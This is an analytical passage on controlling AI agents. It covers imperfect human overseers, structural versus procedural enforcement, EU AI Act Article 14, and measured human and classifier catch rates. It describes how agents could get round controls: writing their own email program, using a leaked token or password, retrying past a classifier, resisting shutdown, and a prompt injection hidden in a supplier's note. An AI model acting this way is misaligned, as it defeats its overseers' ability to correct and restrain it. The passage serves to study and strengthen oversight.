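A perfect overseer allows all the good actions and stops all the bad ones, so deferring is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. Now suppose that the overseer allows 97% of good actions and stops 13.6% of bad ones. Deferring is then worth

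$$0.8 \times 0.97 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 0.864 \times 30 \approx 2.6$$

The payoffs and probabilities are assumed, and the 97% is safest treated as assumed too. The 13.6% catch rate for human approval was measured.

Deferring to this overseer is still better than acting alone, but it adds only about 0.6, less than a tenth of the 6 that a perfect overseer would add. If the delay and the use of the overseer's time outweigh that gain, the review isn't worth having. An overseer who stopped the same share of bad actions but refused more than about one in ten good ones would do more harm than good. But an overseer who allows 97% of good actions only needs to stop more than 4% of bad ones for deferring to be better than acting alone, before counting the delay and the overseer's time.

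When overseers are imperfect, the agent's certainty also matters. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. In the example, a robot that is certain the action is worth $+10$ gets 10 by acting and 9.7 by asking. With the same overseer and payoffs, asking stops being worthwhile once the robot is more than about 93% sure that the action is good. A robot that is confident but wrong would therefore bypass the human when the human might have helped. So I would set rules in advance for which lifecycle decisions an agent must refer to a person, rather than let the agent choose.

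The model also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that uncertainty doesn't help if the goal is wrong. They imagine an agent that maximises people's "internal satisfaction" without knowing what produces it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

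The example's catch rate of 13.6% would make human control a weak safeguard, but lifecycle decisions differ from routine approvals in ways that could raise or lower the rate. The head of finance signs one mandate every 90 days, so she can spend an afternoon on it and ask a colleague. But she also has to foresee 90 days of invoices, whereas a clerk who approves a payment can see the actual invoice. I think the fourth premise is the weakest, and that it is plausible only where the decisions are few and the people making them have time and information. This is a reason to give people fewer decisions, but it doesn't show that agents would make them better.

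### Authority that follows the evidence

A mandate signed in October stays the same size until December, even if everything around the agent changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* proposes that software should instead recalculate an agent's authority whenever the relevant conditions change. As in Zhang and Zhang's model, the principal sets a ceiling. The software then works out how much of it the current evidence justifies:

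1. It checks which pieces of evidence are still valid and apply to the present situation. For example, a test of the invoice agent on domestic invoices remains a valid test, but it doesn't apply when the company starts paying suppliers abroad.
2. It works out which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports.
3. It applies a policy that turns those claims into limits, which can never exceed the ceiling.

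A share-trading prototype with a simulated broker had a ceiling of 30,000 dollars per order, and its policy initially let the agent place live orders of up to 10,000 dollars by itself. The market then moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered. The agent hadn't changed, but the software removed its live trading, lowered its maximum to 1,000 dollars and let it only propose simulated orders. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its authority. In another test, the software approved an order but rejected it after such a change, before it reached the broker. Changing the dashboard's colour theme didn't affect the agent's authority.

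In a separate benchmark, recalculating an agent's authority took under four microseconds, not counting the time needed to gather the evidence. A human would probably react much more slowly, so for reducing authority, automatic recalculation seems clearly better than waiting for a person.

The case is weaker for expanding authority. The prototype restored authority that the agent had held before, but the experiments didn't test gradual expansion from a low starting point. The software also reacts only to changes that somebody has listed as relevant. The result depends on the policy as well as the evidence. Given identical evidence about the same agent, a cautious policy ended live trading and set a limit of 1,000 dollars, while another let live trading continue up to 5,000. Writing the policy therefore still involves a judgement about risk, which a human should make for the same reasons as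 before. The proposal fits the four-premise argument fairly well because people still decide the ceiling and the policy, though they no longer decide individual grants.

### Agents that write their own rules

If the invoice agent deals with 60 suppliers' agents, none of the 61 companies can set rules for all the agents. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) would have the agents themselves propose, debate and vote on rules, then publish them as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a shared public ledger. Other software carries out the work within those contracts. Humans judge the results, and because every agent has a registered owner, penalties and rewards reach a person.

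In this design, only humans can change the foundational contracts, which contain the system's mandate and hard limits. Humans also set values such as the minimum deposit and the threshold for freezing suspicious work, while agents set budgets, deadlines and quality standards. If the humans ignore a warning, software can freeze the work without them.

In support, Ruan and Zhang cite Elinor Ostrom's research on people who share a limited resource. Groups that couldn't communicate achieved 37% of the possible efficiency, while groups that talked repeatedly and set their own penalties achieved 97–100%. People also complied better with rules they had made themselves than with identical rules imposed on them. It is unclear how far this applies to AI agents. In one replication they cite, agents reached full efficiency with agreements and penalties but failed when they could only communicate.

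Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that if each agent is aligned with its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will act as humans intend. I am sceptical for two reasons. First, the claim assumes that owners can align their agents, which nobody can yet establish in advance. Second, agents that each serve a reasonable owner can still do harm together, as when the invoice reader and the messenger jointly leak bank details. Public rules help because anyone can see which services a contract connects, though not how those services work inside. But somebody still has to read the rules, and Ruan and Zhang calculate that a person can't inspect every connection in a large system. I find their design most convincing for systems with many owners. Within one company, somebody already has the authority to set the rules, so there is much less reason to let agents write them.

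Sunehag argues nearly the opposite, that developers should train agents to leave agreements, commitments and project priorities to their users. Within an approved mandate, an agent could still do a lot of work and direct other agents without asking at each step. If a supplier's agent offered the invoice agent a two-year contract in return for faster payment, the invoice agent would refer the offer to the head of finance. The same would apply to household robots and other devices, because requests passed from one device to another could gradually redirect them to purposes nobody had authorised.

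Sunehag's main reason is that groups of agents can acquire goals beyond their assigned tasks, including keeping the group going. For example, agents that followed the message boards before the Hugging Face attack left their own tasks for collective projects. If such groups also decided what to work on, they might put a growing share of their effort into maintaining themselves.

Coordination also takes resources. Sunehag cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's results for a security benchmark. Four agents processed about twice as much text in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about twice as much again. This doesn't prove that human direction takes fewer resources, because a directed team also spends effort on assigning and checking work. Sunehag says a fair comparison would have to count the overhead of both approaches.

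Users can't rely on an agent to refer a decision to them just because its developers trained it to. The agents in the July incident mostly knew what was out of scope and went ahead anyway. The training is still worthwhile, because an agent that refers the two-year contract to the head of finance saves her from having to foresee every such offer. But if the contract matters, the company should also withhold the agent's power to sign it.

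### Abuse and concentration of human authority

People misuse authority too. If the head of finance can create agents, write their mandates and grant them bank access on her own, she can have an agent pay a company she secretly owns. With human clerks, at least one would have to go along with the fraud or fail to notice it. A manager or official who commands thousands of obedient agents needs the cooperation of far fewer people, so keeping lifecycle decisions with humans could mean leaving them to very few people.

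I think this objection is correct, but handing the decisions to agents wouldn't solve the problem. Somebody would still choose the model, write its instructions and own the computers it runs on, and that person's influence would be harder to see. It is better to divide the authority among several people. One person could write the mandate, another could grant the bank access, and anyone who notices something odd could suspend the agent. AgentCity also divides human power to some extent, because the humans who judge the agents can't start new legislation or carry out the work themselves.

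A second signature also helps against honest mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose an action needs approval from two overseers, each of whom allows 97% of good actions and stops 13.6% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, together they allow about 94% of good actions and stop about 25% of bad ones, and deferring is worth about 3.0 instead of 2.6. The gain shrinks if the second overseer just trusts the first, and disappears if they collude. Each extra signature adds delay, so it makes sense to require two for a new agent with bank access, but probably not for one that reads invoices.

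An agent could act as a check on its principal by refusing to make a payment that looks fraudulent, and humans would still control lifecycle decisions. The four parts of corrigibility require an agent to accept correction and not to deceive, but not to carry out every order. If the invoice agent refuses the payment, the company can still suspend or replace it. If the agent instead resists suspension because it distrusts the person who ordered it, it needs to be right about that person. It could easily be wrong, as was the agent that gave its administrator rights to a stranger with a copied display name.

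## The difference between structural and procedural enforcement

Suppose the company decides that only the head of finance may raise the invoice agent's payment limit. It could keep the limit in a settings file and tell the agent never to edit it without asking her. Or it could keep the limit in the payment software, which accepts a new figure only with her digital signature. The rule is the same in both cases, but the agent can break it only in the first, because it can edit the file but can't produce her signature.

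Enforcement is structural against a party that is unable to act without the required human decision. It is procedural against a party that is able to act without it but has an instruction or a duty not to.

Both definitions refer to a party because the same gate can stop one party and not another. The agent can't raise the limit without the signature, but the payment software's administrator might be able to switch off the signature check, with only company policy to prevent it. The gate is then structural against the agent and procedural against the administrator.

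Claude Code has a gate like this. A company's administrator can write a managed settings file that stops the agent from reading certain files, turns off the mode that skips permission checks, and makes the program ignore developers' own permission rules. Developers can't loosen these restrictions by editing their own settings, but the administrator can by editing the managed file, and so can a developer with administrator rights on their own laptop.

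### Which act, and by which route

Computer scientists made a similar distinction years before today's AI agents existed. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) models a group of agents as a transition system, a map of the states the group can be in and the steps between them. "Regimentation" makes some paths through the map inaccessible, so agents can't break the rule, while "sanctioning" leaves those paths open but discourages agents from taking them.

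The same idea makes the definition of structural enforcement more exact. Write $\Pi_p$ for the set of paths that party $p$ can bring about, $x$ for the act and $d$ for the human decision. Enforcement is structural against $p$ if

$$\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi_p: \quad x \text{ occurs in } \pi \;\Rightarrow\; d \text{ occurs earlier in } \pi$$

"Every path" is a hard condition to meet. The clerk's old bank token, for example, lets the agent make a 6,000-euro payment without going through the payment software. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that bypasses the company-controlled email tool by writing its own program to send email. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, where a check sits determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block.

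Whether a control is structural also depends on exactly which act it is meant to prevent. If an agent has no permission to send email, it can't send any, so the control on sending email is structural. But suppose the rule is that no customer data may leave the company without a person's approval, and the agent may both query the customer database and send email. Kaptein and colleagues note that ordinary access control can't distinguish harmless use of these two permissions from a leak, because it doesn't take into account what the agent did before. It can therefore block a kind of action, such as sending email, but can't block a particular sequence of permitted actions.

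Regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015). *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that regimentation leaves no room for exceptions, such as a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. The paper's alternative is a chain of rules. A passenger should buy a ticket before boarding, a passenger without one should pay a fine, and if the passenger refuses to pay, a guard should remove them from the train. The chain ends with something the passenger can't ignore. Procedural rules for employees often end the same way, with a cancelled access card. An agent has no money of its own to pay a fine, so for agents the chain is short and usually ends in suspension.

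Procedural enforcement is a wider category than sanctioning, though. It includes an instruction that nobody monitors and that has no penalty attached.

### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse with it

Knowing whether a measure is technical or organisational isn't enough to tell whether it is structural or procedural. A system prompt that tells an agent to ask before paying is software, but it is procedural because the agent can pay without asking. Keeping a chequebook in a safe involves no software, but if only the head of finance has the key, it is structural against a clerk who can't open the safe.

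The word "control" makes this difference easy to miss. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning how to deploy agents, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and the US standards institute NIST both use the word for organisational policies as well as technical mechanisms. In its example, a policy restricts access to protected data, and an authorisation check enforces the restriction when the agent requests the data. A company buying a product with "40 controls" should ask how many are technical mechanisms.

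Automatic enforcement can also be procedural. Many agents automatically check their own output, for example with a content filter or a step in which the model criticises its draft. Kaptein and colleagues call this self-regulation, and point out that because the checks are part of the agent's own code, an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses them. A manual control can be structural, such as a requirement that a bank employee countersign each transfer by hand, if the agent has no other way to send money.

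In *ElephantBroker*, Lupascu and Lupascu (2026) describe their own agent software, which can apply the same automatic check in two ways. A guard checks a proposed action and returns a verdict. If the verdict is only advice, the agent can still go ahead. With the product's firewall, the verdict may be the same, but other software intercepts the tool call and can stop it, so the agent no longer has the power to act on a rejected proposal.

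Structural enforcement always prevents the forbidden act. Procedural enforcement often aims to prevent it too, as an instruction to ask first does, but it can also deal with the act afterwards. A log can't block a payment, because it records the payment only after the money has gone. It can still deter people who fear discovery from breaking a procedural rule, provided somebody reads it and the person who broke the rule can't delete the entry.

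### Trained compliance

Training can make an agent likely to respect a limit that it could cross. This trained compliance is a property of the agent, whereas structural and procedural enforcement are arrangements that people make around it.

Procedural enforcement against an agent depends on trained compliance. The instruction "ask before you pay" works only if the model tends to follow instructions. Trained compliance can also work without a rule, as when an agent refuses a payment that looks fraudulent although nobody told it to check for fraud. Structural enforcement, where it holds, stops the act whether or not the agent is compliant. Compliance still matters where the structure has an unnoticed gap, such as the clerk's old token, which a compliant agent may find and leave unused.

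Trained compliance doesn't become structural enforcement, however strong it is. Suppose the invoice agent crosses a limit once in 10,000 payments. It makes about 2,570 payments during its 90-day mandate, so it has a 23% chance of crossing the limit at least once. A company with 100 such agents should expect about 26 crossings. These figures apply only if nobody is trying to cause a crossing. A fraudster who finds wording that makes the agent cross the limit can put it on every invoice.

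*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways training can weaken compliance. A language model learns from text that contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and it may learn to do the same. Developers may then train it further by trial and error in an environment that rewards evasion, perhaps unintentionally. For example, if an automated grader gives full marks to work that only looks finished, the model learns to produce such work. In either case, the agent might evade oversight even if its prompt clearly forbids this.

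This argument shows what can happen, not how often, but it does show that a company can't make an agent comply just by writing better instructions. Compliance depends largely on the vendor's training, and a new version of the model may comply more or less. Experience after deployment can also change how well an agent complies. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which one compromised agent used ordinary messages to teach others to bypass safety policies.

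A model may also stay within a limit because it isn't capable enough to find a way past it. Nobody arranged this protection, and it may disappear with the next model, though it can look like structural enforcement because the agent does lack the power. The company should treat the old bank token as usable even if the current agent has never worked out how to use it.

### Hard cases

In the table below, the user is whoever runs the agent day to day, the administrator configures the system for the company, and the vendor supplies the software in which the control runs. The agent has its own account with limited rights, and the user isn't an administrator.

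| Control | Agent | User | Administrator | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt to ask first | Procedural | Procedural | Procedural | Procedural |
| An approval dialog with "don't ask again" | Structural until the user picks that option, then no barrier to matching calls | Procedural | Procedural | Procedural |
| A protected code branch with an administrator override | Structural | Structural | Procedural | Procedural |
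| An approver's password in a file that the agent can read | Procedural | Procedural if the user can read the file too | Procedural | Procedural |
| A classifier that blocks most dangerous actions | Structural for what it catches, no barrier to what it misses | The same, unless the user can switch it off | Procedural | Procedural |
| A signing key held only by the head of finance, with the signature checked by the bank | Structural | Structural | Structural | Structural |

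The approval dialog requires a human decision because the agent can't click the button, but a single click can also approve later actions. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, "don't ask again" creates a standing permission for a shell command, but for file edits it lasts only until the end of the session. A user who chooses this option has complied with a rule that a human must have authorised the command at some point. If the rule is that a human must look at each use, the user has bypassed it, and the agent has done nothing wrong.

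A protected branch is a version of a program's code that nobody can change without a specified approval, usually because the finished product is built from it. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at MewDesign, which sells an AI design tool. Its agents plan changes, write code, review it and release it for testing, but only people can merge code into the production branch and release it to customers. The paper calls this a strong boundary but excludes compromised human accounts from its scope. That exclusion matters because developers often run agents under their own accounts. If the developer is an administrator, the agent inherits the power to override the branch's protection, and the administrator's column in the table applies to the agent too.

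If an agent can read the approver's password, the approval gate also depends on the agent's trained compliance not to use it, though the system's diagram may show a sound gate. The software checks that the approver has logged in, but it can't distinguish the approver from an agent that has the approver's password. The company can fix this cheaply by having the approver confirm on a separate device that the agent can't reach.

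A classifier fits the definitions least well. The agent can't perform an action the classifier blocks, but nobody can list in advance which dangerous actions the classifier will miss. *AI-GRACE* recommends that, where feasible, software also enforce the most consequential prohibitions without relying on the agent's interpretation. For the invoice agent, this could mean combining a classifier that looks for suspicious invoices with a fixed list of accounts the payment software will pay.

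The human-held key is a structural control against all four parties but not against the head of finance, who can sign without reading. A policy that tells her to read first is only procedural. Bank staff could also make the transfer without her signature if they ignored the bank's rules. Every structural control depends on a trusted base of hardware, software and people that must work as intended, and it is procedural at best against the people in that base.

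### Who can bypass it, at what cost and with what trace

Two controls with the same label in the table can differ greatly in strength. Prompts and protected branches, for example, are both procedural against an administrator. But the administrator can reword a prompt in seconds without anyone noticing, while overriding a protected branch might require a colleague's help and might alert the whole team. The label is therefore less informative than who can bypass the control, how much effort that takes, and what trace it leaves.

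Four ways of protecting the invoice agent's limit then compare as follows:

| Protection | Who can bypass it | At what cost | With what trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to edit the settings file | The agent and anyone else who can edit the file | One edit | None, unless something records changes to the file |
| A signature check in the payment software | The administrator | A few minutes, and a job if someone finds out | A log entry that the administrator can delete |
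| The same check, with the log kept by the auditors | The administrator | The same, but discovery is much likelier | A log entry that the administrator can't delete |
| A cap at the bank that only two directors can raise | Bank staff, or one director with both keys | Fraud, and probably a criminal case | Records at the bank |

Moving the log to the auditors does not change the yes-or-no classification, but it may deter a dishonest administrator better than a more elaborate signature check would.

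Cost depends on the party. Many office procedures hold partly because bypassing them is tedious, and software doesn't get bored. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of attempts at a dangerous action, independently each time, and the agent may try as often as it likes. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which passes 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299. A person would probably give up, whereas an agent could make 299 attempts before lunch. If the software suspends the agent after the third block, the chance of success falls to about 3%. The classifier is no better than before, but an attempt now costs the agent something.

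A trace can also mislead. When the agent approves its own payment with the clerk's password, the log shows an approval by the clerk. That is worse than no entry, because a reviewer would blame the clerk and see no reason to investigate who approved the payment.

Pang and colleagues grade their own controls in roughly this way, giving each a strength and a remaining risk. Approval to release code for testing applies to one exact version, and software checks who gave the approval and whether an agent has already used it. The code could still change in the short interval between the check and the release. To avoid duplicate work, each agent posts a notice that it has taken an item, but this depends on cooperation, and two agents can still end up working on the same item. The tools enforce some of the limits on what each agent may touch, and the rest rely on written instructions.

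They also give an example of a control that held. A new version of the code appeared after someone had approved a change for testing, and the workflow blocked it from going ahead on the old approval and test results. Five changes reached this stage. Three went on to a test release and two stopped. The numbers are small and come from the company itself, with no comparison group. But an honest list of remaining risks is more useful to a buyer than a claim that humans control every release.

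### Machine guards and weapon locks

Safety engineers have ranked controls in a similar way for decades. The version from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health has five levels, from most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls such as a guard over a blade, administrative controls such as training and warning signs, and protective equipment. Administrative controls rank below engineering controls because they work only while everyone keeps following them, even when tired at the end of a shift.

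For the invoice agent, the signature check is an engineering control and the prompt is an administrative one. The company could instead use the two highest levels, which don't involve a gate, by removing the agent's access to the bank or letting it prepare payments that only a person can send. These options are easy to overlook when people start by asking how to supervise an agent that already has access.

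Engineering controls also depend on how the constrained party behaves. Some industrial presses run only while the operator holds down two buttons, to keep both hands away from the moving parts. This protects an operator who is careless for a second, but one in a hurry can tape a button down. The ranking probably applies with more force to agents than to machines, because an agent may look for a way around its controls.

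The United States added structural enforcement to an existing rule for its nuclear weapons in Europe. In the 1950s, it had stationed the weapons with its NATO allies under rules that kept them in American custody. When members of a congressional committee toured the bases in late 1960, they found that in some places a single American sentry stood between an allied crew and an armed aircraft. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks, later known as permissive action links, for the weapons assigned to NATO forces. The custody rules remained, but a crew that overpowered the sentry still couldn't arm a locked weapon without the right code. Later versions of the locks disabled the weapon after several wrong codes, which discourages guessing just as suspending an agent does.

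The locks were a structural barrier for the crews but not for whoever held the codes. A crew that lost contact with its commanders couldn't receive a code. Partly for that reason, the US Navy left its missile submarines without such locks for decades and relied on procedures that needed several officers to act together. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force for years set the unlock code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that it would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, any crew could have opened the locks, because everyone knew the code.

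### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays invoices would usually fall outside this category, but one that decides on loans would fall within it. The rules are in Article 14. Under its third paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and can be of either or both of two types:

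- Measures that the provider, the company that develops the system, builds into it before selling it or putting it into service, when this is technically feasible.
- Measures that the provider identifies beforehand and that the deployer, the organisation using the system, can put in place.

The Act's distinction concerns who supplies the measure, although it resembles the one between structural and procedural enforcement. A provider can build in a prompt that tells a loan agent to consult a person before each rejection, but this is still a procedural constraint on the agent. A deployer can impose a structural constraint by having a human official hold the key needed to send a rejection letter. The Act also accepts measures supplied by the deployer on their own, so it doesn't generally require oversight to be built in.

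*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closer to a structural requirement. Where appropriate, the measures should guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This condition is party-relative because it covers overrides by the system but not by an administrator. Under the recital, overseers should also have the necessary competence, training and authority. But recitals guide the interpretation of a law and don't create duties themselves, and "where appropriate" is open to wide interpretation.

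The article's strictest rule is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Because the rule restrains the deployer, a system that only stops its own software from acting wouldn't be enough. The rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two confirmations would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

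Nannini and colleagues argue that overseeing agents requires external constraints as well as instructions. Under the Act's cybersecurity requirements, they don't count a prompt such as "do not delete files" as a security control. If an agent's job is to summarise emails, its mailbox interface should let it read messages but offer no way to send or delete them. They apply the same reasoning to Article 14. Training may have taught the agent to evade oversight despite its instructions, so oversight must work whether or not the agent cooperates.

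They also think the system should do more than block forbidden actions. It should determine who in the organisation has authority over an action and get that person's informed decision before it happens. For the loan agent, an application close to the threshold for rejection might need a senior official, while a clear case might need only a later check. To limit delays, the software would hold only the steps that depend on the pending decision and let the agent continue with the rest. They say no existing system does all of this.

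The technical part of the argument is convincing, because a measure that depends on the agent's cooperation can't protect against an uncooperative one. The legal part is less certain. Article 14 doesn't mention agents or external constraints, and Nannini and colleagues themselves point out that it requires the ability to intervene only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A provider whose agent can do little harm could reasonably argue that an instruction and a weekly review are enough.

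They wrote in April 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply from that August. The EU has since postponed those rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already in service by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains, though the position of public authorities is unclear.

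Providers can't avoid Article 14 by adding a person or splitting an agent into parts. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, and agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose count as one system.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements of the Act. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Until there is a standard on human oversight, providers have to work from Article 14 itself, which doesn't specify whether an instruction in a prompt counts as an oversight measure.

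## What human approval catches

An approval gate stops a bad action only if the person reviewing it refuses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of how often people refuse such actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command.

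Anthropic put the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a model approves or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The published totals also show how the two sets of decisions overlap:

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
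| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If a person had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. These figures give little reason to expect that a tired reviewer can make up for a classifier's mistakes, although a person who saw only the commands the classifier let through might have read them more carefully.

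Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, some of the drop could reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

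### How far to trust the comparison

The rate for developers at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and a developer may well be more careful with a command that would delete her own production database. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful, and the command was clearly dangerous. In ordinary work the danger is often harder to see.

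Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this study, so the comparison can't rule out indiscriminate blocking. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff in a separate dataset. If the current version is similar, its high score doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

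Anthropic published the study in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it was justifying a change to its own product. It also had a commercial reason for the change, since it says customers who adopt auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes. Even so, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, and it's hard to see how the weaknesses of the study's design could explain the whole gap. The result is less informative about people who review slowly and carefully, for whom Anthropic itself calls the switch "arguably a regression".

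A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm across all sessions.

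### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier figure was 93%). A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so the rate could be high simply because the agent rarely does anything wrong. The tester study is better evidence of how carefully people review, because everyone in it had the dangerous command to catch.

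Human approval can't catch anything when nobody is asked, and many users have arranged to see fewer prompts or none. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a Python program can run other commands. It is unclear whether those are shares of all users or of the users with a rule. In 80 of the 290 reports of trouble with agents and files analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user had let actions through automatically.

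Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but 3% of single actions. One explanation is that people judge plans better than single actions. A plan describes what the agent intends in terms users can compare with what they wanted, and they see it once, before any work depends on it. A permission prompt for a single action shows a line of code while they are in the middle of something else. If this explanation is right, people should spend their attention on mandates and plans, and much less on individual actions.

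The gap is only weak evidence, because there are at least three other explanations for it. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, because the agent has to guess what a vague request means. People who ask for a plan may have chosen to review their agent closely, or may have a harder task. And rejecting a plan often means asking for a change, so it may have little to do with safety. The 39% figure also doesn't show that users reject the right plans. To find out, someone would have to plant a harmful step in a plan and count how many people notice it, as Anthropic did with commands.

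### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, until approving becomes a habit. For example, a clerk might approve the invoice agent's 151st payment without reading it. A shorter queue would help with fatigue but not with automation bias, which is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it. A clerk with this bias might read the first payment of the morning, notice that the supplier's account number is new, and approve the payment anyway, assuming the agent had checked it.

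Fatigue can explain the testers' drop from 17% to 5%, but not why 83% of them approved the dangerous command when it came early. They may have relied too much on the agent (automation bias), failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment. The study can't separate these causes, but it suggests that rest breaks and shorter queues would not solve most of the problem.

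*Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno and colleagues, warns designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only show that the person was tired of being asked. If a system learns from 50 hurried clicks that a clerk "always approves" a particular supplier, and stops asking, it now has a standing permission that nobody decided to grant.

Attackers could exploit both weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to win their approval with harmless-looking summaries. A fraudster who controls what appears on invoices might send 60 small, routine ones before the fraudulent one.

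### What the prompt shows

An attentive person can still approve something harmful if the prompt omits important information. Among the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved uninformative prompts. Approving a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script allows whatever code the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans up a project and rebuilds it. The command deletes temporary files in one folder but the source code and its history in another, because a separate file determines what "clean" means, so a reviewer cannot tell from the command alone what it will delete.

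One approach is to run the command first in an isolated copy of the workspace, record what it does, and then decide whether to keep the result. In the reported test, a model rather than a person reviewed the record. On a benchmark of tools that look innocent but cause harm, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. The model blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The method works for files but not for bank transfers, which can't be tried and then undone.

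Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the effect of giving people better information. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

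Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The first group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and the second also saw the action's exact details. The third saw the user's original instruction and a complete log of earlier steps as well. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but organised around the consequence. A sentence explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps that showed this.

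| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

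Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. Organising them by consequence may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. This format didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30. The sample was small, and Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance, so they describe it as exploratory.

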